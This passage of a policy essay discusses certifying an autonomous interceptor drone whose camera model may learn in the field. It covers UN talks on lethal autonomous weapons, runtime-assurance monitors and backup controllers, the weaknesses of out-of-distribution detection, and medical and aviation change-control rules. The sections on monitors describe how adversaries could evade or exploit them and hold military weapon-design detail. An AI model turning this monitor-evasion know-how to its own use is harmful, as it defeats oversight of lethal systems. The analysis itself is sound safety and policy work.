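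Governments disagreed about how far the clause should reach. Italy supported it as a limit on systems that keep learning after activation and could alter parameters that humans had entered. The chair of the talks removed the phrase "while active in an operational context", reasoning that self-initiated changes are undesirable at any time. Turkey asked to restore the phrase, and the United States doubted that the measure would always be necessary to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) described the clause as ensuring that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

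The experts adopted their report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Hours earlier, Turkey had said that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. The report therefore seems to keep the clause in some form, although Turkey's interpretation would leave considerable room for learning.

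The final text lost other provisions that matter for assurance. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Britain had noted during the talks that predictability, explainability and traceability have no distinct legal meaning. That is a fair objection to using the terms without definitions, but deleting them also removed a natural reason to ask for test results.

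These arguments over wording reflect a disagreement about control. The United States holds that control can include measures taken before a weapon's use. On that view, careful testing and a written domain might be enough for a weapon that nobody can reach after launch. Switzerland accepted indirect control but wanted states to set technical and operational limits as well as assess the weapon beforehand. Ireland argued that a judgment made once, before activation, becomes less meaningful the longer a weapon operates by itself. That argument is stronger for a weapon that learns in use, because the weapon changes as well as its surroundings.

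### The November 2026 review conference

In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' report. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single objection can block a decision.

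Governments do agree that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They also accept that responsibility stays with people and that some form of control and human judgment is needed. They disagree about whether control is a legal requirement in its own right, whether the listed measures are compulsory, and whether any new rules should bind. An official certifying a weapon today therefore has to work from texts of very different force:

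| Text | Who must follow it | What it means for a weapon that learns in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International humanitarian law | All parties to an armed conflict | Its use must comply, whatever the technology |
| Article 36 | States that have joined Additional Protocol I | Lawyers must review it if it counts as new |
| The Pentagon's 2023 directive | The Pentagon and the US armed services | Further changes require testing |
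| 2023 Political Declaration | Nobody is legally bound | Endorsing states should check that critical safety features have not degraded |
| UN experts' report of September 2026 | Nobody is legally bound | It apparently limits changes to mission parameters without human involvement |

### Could learning protect civilians?

The argument that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian harm supports automation but not field learning in particular, because a frozen weapon could deliver the same benefit. According to a 2018 US paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. Russia made a similar claim in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The case for field learning needs evidence that correcting errors in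 use prevents harm that would otherwise occur before a scheduled update.

Suppose an air-taxi service opens near the base, and a reusable interceptor wrongly accepts 10% of air taxis. It meets about seven of them in the 24 days before an update is ready, so the chance of at least one attack is

$$1-0.9^7 \approx 0.52$$

or 52%. If the interceptor learned perfectly from its first encounter, the chance would fall to 10%. But that assumes somebody tells it what it met, and if the crew already knows that air taxis are flying nearby, it can suspend launches and bring the risk close to zero. Learning would have a real advantage only when the crew could not suspend launches without leaving the base exposed.

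The argument is stronger for the bomber's navigation. If satellite fixes show that the drone consistently drifts towards a row of houses, blocking the correction could make the next strike more dangerous. The duty to take feasible precautions might even favour allowing the correction. A sensible rule would therefore permit bounded corrections to a weapon's position but forbid changes to what it classifies as a target.

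### Could anyone check a ban?

Sceptics object that outsiders cannot verify a ban on field learning. A frozen interceptor and a learning one may look identical in flight, and a state could switch learning on after an inspection. Turkey insisted that the experts' report should not require states to share source code or training data, which inspectors would probably need.

Recovered weapons can offer some evidence of learning in use. If two units left the factory with the same model version, their parameters should still match exactly, and a difference suggests that at least one has changed itself. If one unit in ten in a rival's fleet has learned, and investigators recover ten intact units whose original version they know, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten has changed. Investigators would have to examine stored state as well as parameters, and rule out a scheduled update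 before attributing a difference to learning. They could not make the comparison at all if the weapons had destroyed themselves.

The objection is therefore serious against relying on a treaty to restrain rivals, but much weaker against a national ban. An authority certifying its own army's interceptors can demand the software, record the approved parameters and compare them with a unit's current parameters whenever it returns. States also accept rules of war that nobody can verify in advance, including the ban on attacking civilians.

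A state's temptation to cheat depends on how much it would gain from learning in use. Fast scheduled updates give the interceptor much of that benefit. A jammer that must respond to unfamiliar radars within seconds would benefit far more from learning in use. But the UN experts' report covers systems capable of engaging targets "in a way that results in loss of life", which probably excludes many jammers. The report may therefore not cover the systems for which learning in use has the strongest military case.

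## Onboard safeguards when nobody can intervene

If an opponent jams the radio link, an operator can no longer call off an interceptor that is flying at a light aeroplane, and only equipment on board can stop it. That equipment can enforce limits that engineers chose before launch, but it can't reproduce an operator's judgment.

### What can replace a stop command

A timer is the simplest substitute. Suppose the interceptor flies for at most two minutes, at 60 metres a second, with a tailwind of up to 15 metres a second. It then travels at most

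$$(60+15)\times 120 = 9{,}000 \text{ metres}$$

so even if its navigation fails completely, it cannot attack anything more than 9 kilometres from the base. While the navigation works, another check can turn the interceptor back at the 3-kilometre boundary of its certified domain. An opponent might shift that boundary by transmitting false satellite signals, but would find it much harder to interfere with a clock inside the interceptor. Both limits also serve the Pentagon directive's rule that a weapon must end an engagement it cannot complete as its commander intended.

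The software can also refuse to attack when the model's confidence is low. This removes doubtful cases but does little about confident mistakes, such as a helicopter that scores 0.9 in every frame. Raising the attack threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would delay that attack only from the seventh frame to the tenth, or a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. It would also let a hostile drone in fog escape if it scored a steady 0.75.

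Detecting unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch mistakes that the model scores highly. The software estimates whether a picture resembles the training data and can block an attack if it doesn't, even when the model's score is high.

Each of these checks needs a default safe action for when it fails. The interceptor's default is to turn away and come down on empty ground. The default must not depend on the part that has just failed. If mud covers the camera, the interceptor can't use it to find an empty field, so it should carry a map of suitable fields.

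### A monitor, a switch and a simple backup

Runtime assurance arranges such checks around a component that nobody can fully verify. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. On the interceptor, the following cycle would run many times a second:

1. The camera model and steering software propose a command, such as "keep flying towards the object".
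2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the interceptor.
3. If the interceptor would stay within its limits, a switch passes the command to the controls.
4. Otherwise, the switch gives control to a backup that turns the interceptor away.

The monitor has to act before the interceptor reaches a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by US Air Force and university researchers, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but it is no longer safe. If the interceptor needs half a second to react and can accelerate sideways at 30 metres per second squared, then flying straight at its boundary, it needs

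$$60 \times 0.5 + \frac{60^2}{30} = 150 \text{ metres}$$

to react and turn. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 150 metres before the boundary.

Let $S$ be the set of positions and velocities from which the backup can keep the interceptor inside the boundary. The monitor lets a command through only if the interceptor's next state will still be in $S$, and the backup never takes it out of $S$. If the interceptor starts in $S$, it therefore stays there for the whole flight. This argument doesn't depend on the camera model, so the interceptor stays inside the boundary however badly the model performs, and engineers don't need to repeat the proof after retraining the model. But the proof does depend on how sharply the interceptor can turn, how accurately it navigates, and the wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees fail when the real vehicle differs significantly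 from the equations.

Engineers have turned this idea into a civil aviation standard, ASTM International's F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (ASTM, 2017), covered uncrewed aircraft. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM, 2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. It places an input manager, a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch around that function. According to its contents list, the worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and an adaptive neural network, so the architecture can surround a component that changes in use.

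The Department of Defense describes a similar architecture in its 2025 guidebook on testing AI, but its decision module has a harder job. It considers whether:

- the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during training;
- the input lies outside the range of the developers' data;
- the output lies outside the range seen during training;
- a tiny change in the input would sharply change the output.

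These questions concern whether the model can be trusted, whereas a boundary monitor needs only the vehicle's position and motion. A decision module can answer them wrongly, so testers must measure how often it does. They must also check that the switch works in time, that the backup can handle the situations in which it takes over, and that the parts don't interfere with one another. On the interceptor, a single overheated processor could stop both the model and the monitor. A separate chip that starts the turn whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the main processor would reduce that risk.

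### How fighter jets avoid the ground

The best-known fielded example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when a pilot fails to steer an aircraft away from the ground. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, and the link worked, but the student was unconscious. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

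Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When delaying recovery any longer would bring the aircraft too close to the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Hobbs and colleagues report that developers based this timing on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled out when they felt they had to. The developers set a rule that a recovery should start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

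In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog, who managed flight tests for NASA, says the system must first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. This order matters because pilots can switch the system off, and one test pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make them do so. The system also must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

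Developers spent 22 years on the anti-crash system and flew more than 2,500 automatic recoveries on a test F-16. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the manufacturer's count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes a confirmed recovery of an F-22 over Alaska. These safety claims are unusually convincing because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive.

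The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground. The service record alone can't establish that figure. Even if the 12 saved jets were the only F-16s that ever needed rescuing, 12 successes out of 12 would show with 95% confidence only that the system works at least 78% of the time. The rest of the evidence has to come from test recoveries and engineering analysis. The count of saves also leaves out false recoveries, which an authority would want to know about.

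Air forces evidently find the evidence persuasive. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs with the upgrade by the end of 2028. Lawmakers had pressed for it after an F-16V disappeared in January 2026. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the loss. A safeguard that relies on the aircraft's computers may not help in such a case.

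Auto GCAS has two advantages over any monitor of the interceptor's camera model. Its designers have an accurate map of the ground, which nobody disguises. It can also do nothing in uncertain cases, because a trained pilot is still flying. If the interceptor's monitor did nothing, an unverified model would stay in control, so the monitor should default to turning the interceptor away when its own sensors fail.

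### What a monitor does to the interceptor's error rate

Suppose the makers add a monitor that checks each decision to attack. It stops 80% of wrong acceptances and, by mistake, 5% of correct ones. The wrong-acceptance rate falls from 1% to $1\% \times 0.2 = 0.2\%$, and the share of hostile drones that the interceptor correctly engages falls from 90% to $90\% \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$. On unfamiliar objects, the monitor stops only 30% of errors:

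| Measure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong acceptances, familiar objects | 1% | 0.2% |
| Wrong acceptances, unfamiliar objects, if the model is no worse on them | 1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong acceptances, unfamiliar objects, if the model is ten times worse on them | 10% | 7% |
| Hostile drones correctly engaged | 90% | 85.5% |

If a fifth of non-targets are unfamiliar and the model is ten times worse on them, the overall rate falls from 2.8% to

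$$0.8 \times 0.2\% + 0.2 \times 7\% = 1.56\%$$

which is still above the limit. About 90% of the remaining mistakes now involve unfamiliar objects, compared with 71% before. A test programme that used only familiar objects would show a fivefold improvement and miss nearly all of these mistakes.

The 80% figure is also expensive to establish, because testers can test the monitor only when the model wrongly accepts a non-target. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor stops at least 80% of these errors, they need to see it stop 14 out of 14. If the model makes one such error in 100 encounters, getting 14 takes about 1,400 flights against non-targets, which would cost $42 million at $30,000 each. Testers can save money by replaying recordings of the model's known mistakes, but most of these will show familiar objects.

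Makers might also rely on the monitor to get a poor model under the limit. With the monitor, a model that wrongly accepts 5% of familiar non-targets would wrongly accept exactly 1%, and a slight improvement would bring it below the limit. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main component and can't replace it. An authority could reasonably set one limit for the model alone and another for the model and monitor together.

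### Why unfamiliar objects are hard to detect

The 30% figure is illustrative, but there is good reason to expect a monitor to do worse on unfamiliar objects. Suppose the camera model has learned to classify anything with several small rotors as a drone, because no crewed aircraft in its training data had them. It will then classify a new air taxi with several rotors as a drone, with high confidence. Training a monitor on the same images would not have required it to distinguish air taxis from drones, so it may not flag the air taxi as unusual. Using a different network for the monitor helps only a little if both networks learned from the same incomplete data.

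Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show this effect with everyday pictures. They trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far each picture's internal features lay from those of the training pictures. Given one picture of a familiar kind and one of a dog, the detector ranked the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The features the model had learned for telling cats from trucks made cats and dogs look much the same.

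Measuring the model's uncertainty has a different problem, because a model can be unsure about a familiar object, such as a distant drone, and confidently misclassify an unfamiliar one, such as an air taxi. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage no real monitor would have. When it had only the original model's features, it still couldn't clearly separate the two groups on difficult datasets. They argue that larger models, more data and combining several models don't remove the basic difficulty.

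Some theoretical results are similarly discouraging. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. One such setting is when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If an air taxi and a helicopter produce the same dark smudge at 800 metres, no software can tell from that picture that one is unfamiliar. However, Fang also finds that some of the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several negative results positive by using a weaker definition of learnability, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This definition is less useful to certifiers than to theorists, because certifiers have to know before release whether the makers collected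 enough data.

Recent experiments suggest that how well these methods work depends heavily on the type of change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander with a learned controller. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect. Changes in how the lander responded to its controls were harder, and the best detector for them involved a trade-off with speed. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a related task, predicting how accurate a model will be on changed data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Existing methods worked on some changes, such as artificial corruption, but not on all complex real-world changes. The interceptor's makers can therefore be moderately hopeful about detecting a wet lens, but much less hopeful about air taxis.

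A detector can also look better than it is because of the pictures used to tune it. Developers often tune a detector on a stand-in collection of "unfamiliar" pictures. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) finds that performance can vary significantly with the collection chosen, and proposes a tuning method that needs only the original training data. Li and colleagues similarly found that the features best at exposing one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others. A monitor tuned on balloons may therefore detect balloons well but miss air taxis. Testers should choose several kinds of unfamiliar object, withhold them from the makers, and report the results for each kind separately.

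### Measuring size instead of identity

A monitor can sometimes avoid the question of familiarity by measuring something physical. Suppose the interceptor carries a laser rangefinder. An object's width is approximately its distance multiplied by the angle it fills in the picture:

$$w \approx d\,\alpha$$

A light aeroplane that spans 0.05 radians at 200 metres is 10 metres wide. If the hostile drones are at most 3 metres wide, the monitor can block attacks on anything wider than 5 metres. Even with a 20% measurement error, the aeroplane would measure at least 8 metres and a drone at most 3.6. A large air taxi would also exceed the limit, even though neither the model nor the monitor had encountered one.

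Engineers can check this size limit with a few hundred flights past objects of known size. They have no such test for whether a target is lawful. That may depend on who owns a drone, what it is doing and who is below it, so a monitor that assessed lawfulness would need the same kind of judgment as the model it was checking. If a television crew's camera drone falls within the limits on size, time and area, those limits will not stop the interceptor from attacking it.

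The size limit has weaknesses too. A helicopter seen head-on, with its rotor blurred, may appear only 2 metres wide. An object's edges are also harder to find against trees than against open sky. An opponent who learned the limit could build a 6-metre drone, which the interceptor would never attack.

Physical limits are especially useful for a model that learns in the field. As long as the learning software can't alter the monitor, the rangefinder or the stored limit, the interceptor will refuse objects that measure over 5 metres, however its camera model changes. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) allows for the learned component still behaving unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep that from affecting safety. This works only for hazards the monitor can recognise. The 80% figure may not hold once the model starts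 learning, because testers measured it on the mistakes of one version. A season of learning may produce different mistakes, and the monitor might stop only 30% of those.

### When turning away is dangerous

A ground robot can usually stop safely, but many machines, such as aeroplanes, can't. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that guide fixed-wing aircraft into safe circling paths and spacecraft into safe orbits. The interceptor can circle only until its battery runs out, so it must reach empty ground before then. If its last safe field is 20 seconds away, the monitor must trigger the turn towards it while at least 20 seconds of power remain, plus a margin for wind.

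*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime monitors protect the vehicle from immediate dangers, such as collisions, without checking whether it can still complete its mission. A delivery robot that safely detours around every obstacle may run out of power on a railway crossing. Its monitor would have allowed each detour because none was dangerous by itself.

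A turn can also come too late to prevent a collision. Suppose a light aeroplane approaches the interceptor head-on at 50 metres a second, giving a closing speed of 110 metres a second. With the same sideways acceleration as before, the interceptor needs 1.15 seconds to move 20 metres out of the way, plus 0.3 seconds for the monitor to decide. The gap closes by about 160 metres in that time, so the monitor must start deciding while the aircraft are farther apart than that. A more accurate detector that takes a second longer would have to start another 110 metres away, where the aeroplane looks smaller and is harder to identify.

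Even a safe turn may let a hostile drone through. Over a season with 100 non-targets and 20 hostile drones, the illustrative monitor prevents an average of 0.8 wrong attacks on familiar objects and lets 0.9 more drones through. That may be worthwhile if many of the non-targets are light aeroplanes, but not if nearly all are geese and the drones carry explosives towards barracks. The makers could improve the balance by having the monitor check only for signs of crewed aircraft.

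Opponents can also exploit refusal. If the interceptor turns away from anything unfamiliar, stripes or a strange outline may protect a drone even when the camera model would have recognised it. A red team should therefore attack the monitor separately, looking for easy ways to trigger it.

Auto GCAS pilots can choose a setting for low flying that has smaller safety buffers and gives less protection. The interceptor's crew could have a similar choice before launch. They might use the strict setting in ordinary traffic and a looser one during a raid, once air traffic control has confirmed that no crewed aircraft are nearby. Testers would need to measure both settings, and the looser one should expire automatically so that a tired crew can't leave it on after the airspace reopens.

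## How civil regulators approve models that will change

The interceptor's makers will want to replace its camera model several times a year, and each time somebody has to decide whether the old approval covers the new version. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars face the same decision. Medical regulators have gone furthest towards approving changes in advance, while aviation regulators still want to examine a finished model.

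### Locked and adaptive medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A company that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again.

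The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different answer in June than in January. "Locked" means nearly the same as "frozen", but the definition is hard to apply to the interceptor because its running score can lead to different decisions on the same frame. The interceptor counts as locked only if "input" means the whole encounter.

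The FDA also separates learning, in which an algorithm determines how to change, from updating, in which the changed version goes into use. A regulator can require a test between the two steps, except when a model learns in the field, which by definition leaves no opportunity for one.

### What a change plan contains

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance. A company submits a predetermined change control plan together with its device. If the agency authorises both, the company can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

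- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance the company expects from it, and how often updates will come. It also specifies whether people or software will make the change, and whether every device will get the same one.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand and install the result.
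- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA kept this structure in the latest edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the guidance covers all three main routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new application. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan is generally selling an illegal product, which the agency can seek to have seized.

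Planned changes have to be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. They can improve accuracy, add compatible equipment, or adapt the device to a group of patients within the population it already serves. The FDA gives these hypothetical examples:

| Device | Change its plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a thermal camera, or letting patients use the software themselves |
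| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with almost no loss of sensitivity | Predicting a crisis before it begins |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Also looking for collapsed lungs |

In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. It needs a new application because the agency approved both the change and the method for checking it. The same would apply to an interceptor programme that promised live test flights but ran short of time and used computer-generated images instead.

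Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and attribute it to barriers not yet identified. Some makers may not intend to change their models. The count also does not show how many of the 43 plans have led to a change in a device.

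### A second version of a lung-scan model

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) covers the first update under that plan.

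The maker kept the original image network and added a second one, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. It trained the new network on the patients it had used for version 1, then tested the combination on 300 others, 83 of whom had the disease. When the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model identifies, and specificity is the share of the others whom it correctly rules out. The maker had to show that sensitivity was above 30% and specificity above 80%, and that neither was more than 10 percentage points worse than before:

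| Measure | Threshold | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10. It classified three more patients correctly in each group, which is too few to show that it is better.

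Suppose version 2 had found only 31 of the 83 patients with the disease, or 37.3%. The update would fail even though 37.3% is above 30%, because a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 30% would find 31 or more about 9% of the time, and the usual statistical test allows only 5%. Under the FDA's guidance, a company should commit in the plan to recording such a failure and leaving the change out, so hospitals would keep using version 1. The company can test the same change again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

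The real update was a fairly mild test of the system. The maker used no data from hospitals where version 1 was in service, and several of its staff helped write the study. Testing both versions on the same 300 patients made the comparison more precise, but the maker had already used those patients' data to get version 1 authorised. Each reuse of a test set makes its results less trustworthy. If a developer tries ten inadequate models on one test set, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40% if the results are independent. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a single planned modification, so this doesn't count against their result. An interceptor programme that produced four or more versions a year would make a fixed test set unreliable much faster.

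The FDA also asks companies to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the original. Suppose every update lowers sensitivity by 4 points, and each confidence interval extends 5 points either way. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, every update stays within the 10-point margin, and three updates take sensitivity from 41% to 29%. The second update fails when compared with the original, because its total loss of 8 points could be as large as 13.

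The army shouldn't copy the margin itself. A 10-point allowance would let the interceptor's wrong-acceptance rate rise from 0.6% to more than 10%. Doctors use Fibresolve alongside other evidence, whereas nobody reviews the interceptor's decision before it rams an object.

### Aircraft and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned systems from learning systems. Developers train a learned system and freeze it before use, so they can do most of the assurance work during design. A learning system keeps changing in service, so assurance has to continue for as long as it does. The agency prefers to proceed in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

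EASA, its European counterpart, accepts only frozen models, so its guidance doesn't cover a collision-warning model that adjusts itself between flights. The model's maker can still retrain it on the ground and submit the new version as a design change. Under European and American aircraft rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability and handling, and major otherwise. The maker would struggle to show that a retrained model is a minor change without first testing it, so the minor category saves less work for a model than for a simple part such as a seat cover.

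SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE have been jointly writing a development process for machine learning in aviation, known as SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. The first edition, still a draft in 2025, covers only models trained offline. Before citing it, a programme should check whether its own authority has accepted a published edition.

Car regulators focus on how manufacturers update software. UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply and the United States does not, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must check whether the update affects any function that needed official approval, such as braking or steering, and go back to the approval authority if it does. If a wireless update fails partway through, the car must be able to return to the earlier software or reach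 a safe state.

The regulation also gives approved software an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An army could use the same method for its 500 interceptors. If technicians install a new model on 50 units a day, half will still have the old one after five days, so a crew needs to know which version it is about to launch.

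The car rules are poorly suited to models that learn in the field. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and a model that adjusts its own parameters receives no package. A manufacturer might therefore argue that such a model is never updated. But if the integrity data cover the model's parameters, the model will no longer match the register after its first adjustment, and an authority could reasonably treat the car as running unapproved software.

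### What the EU AI Act allows

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, whenever somebody substantially modifies it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers of these systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from.

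European law therefore permits field learning in principle, within limits that the provider writes down beforehand, but it is less clear how tight those limits must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify the level of detail, and treats the FDA's change plan as the most developed example to follow. A provider who wrote only that "accuracy may vary with local data" would have set almost no limit on how the model could change.

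None of this applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Union may also add change plans to its medical-device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that makers now often sell static models to avoid the cost of reassessment, and warns that a plan helps only with changes the maker can foresee.

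The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the army's interceptor. If the makers sold the same camera model to a civilian airport, they could no longer rely on that exemption.

### Has any regulator approved field learning?

The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) wrote that the FDA had not yet authorised any fully adaptive algorithm. By June 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising such devices after sale, describes marketed models as "generally locked". There appears to be no public record of a regulator approving an image-recognition model that retrains itself in a safety-critical product without anyone testing the result.

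The nearest approved products are much simpler. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin pump whose dosing software starts with little more than the user's body weight and then adapts to that person's glucose readings. The pump changes its own stored values and acts on them, which is field learning on any broad definition, and it is safety-critical because too much insulin can kill. But the software adjusts doses by a method the FDA had reviewed, a sensor soon shows how the user's glucose responded, and the user can take over. The iLet is good evidence that a regulator will accept learning under those conditions, but that evidence doesn't extend well to an interceptor that revises how it recognizes drones and gets no feedback on whether it was right.

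The FDA has not ruled out more ambitious learning. Its guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, allows devices to adapt continuously, and lets devices in different hospitals change in different ways. The agency recommends that companies set boundaries on automatic updates and discuss them before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning. The lack of approvals may partly reflect a lack of applications, since companies can avoid a difficult review by selling a locked model.

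### A change plan for the interceptor

The army could borrow the medical approach. When senior officials first approve the interceptor, they would also approve a plan for retraining its camera model on new pictures of hostile drones, birds and aircraft. Each version would have to meet the 1% limit on wrong acceptances in fresh trials, with separate results for crewed aircraft. A version that failed would not be deployed. A new kind of sensor, or permission to attack crewed helicopters, would need a new review. The Pentagon directive requires another review when a weapon's algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, and such a plan would help define that phrase.

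Approving a plan for changes in advance could save a good deal of time. Suppose a separate senior review of each version added 30 days to the 24 that retraining, testing and installation already take. If a new countermeasure arrived on average 60 days after each repair, the interceptors would be exposed to an unaddressed countermeasure for an average of 54 of every 114 days, or 47% of the time. With a plan approved in advance, exposure would stay at 29%, and testers would still examine every version.

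The plan can specify how to retrain and test the model without predicting what the next drone will look like, so the objection that nobody can foresee what an opponent will do is weaker than it looks. The more serious difficulties are with what civil regulators take for granted.

One is a stable purpose. Lung disease doesn't change its appearance to escape diagnosis, but an enemy can disguise a drone. If the makers retrain the model to catch drones disguised as light aeroplanes, the interceptor may attack more real light aeroplanes, even though the model's written purpose hasn't changed. The plan should therefore list the objects the interceptor must leave alone and require a new review of any version that attacks more of them, even if its overall error rate has fallen.

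Representative data are also harder for the army to get. The FDA wants companies to test on data from several sites, generally not the ones that supplied the training data. After a raid, the army may have only 40 seconds of video of one new drone over one base, which is little more than one independent example. Staff could build copies of the drone and fly them in other weather, which would help until the opponent changed the design again.

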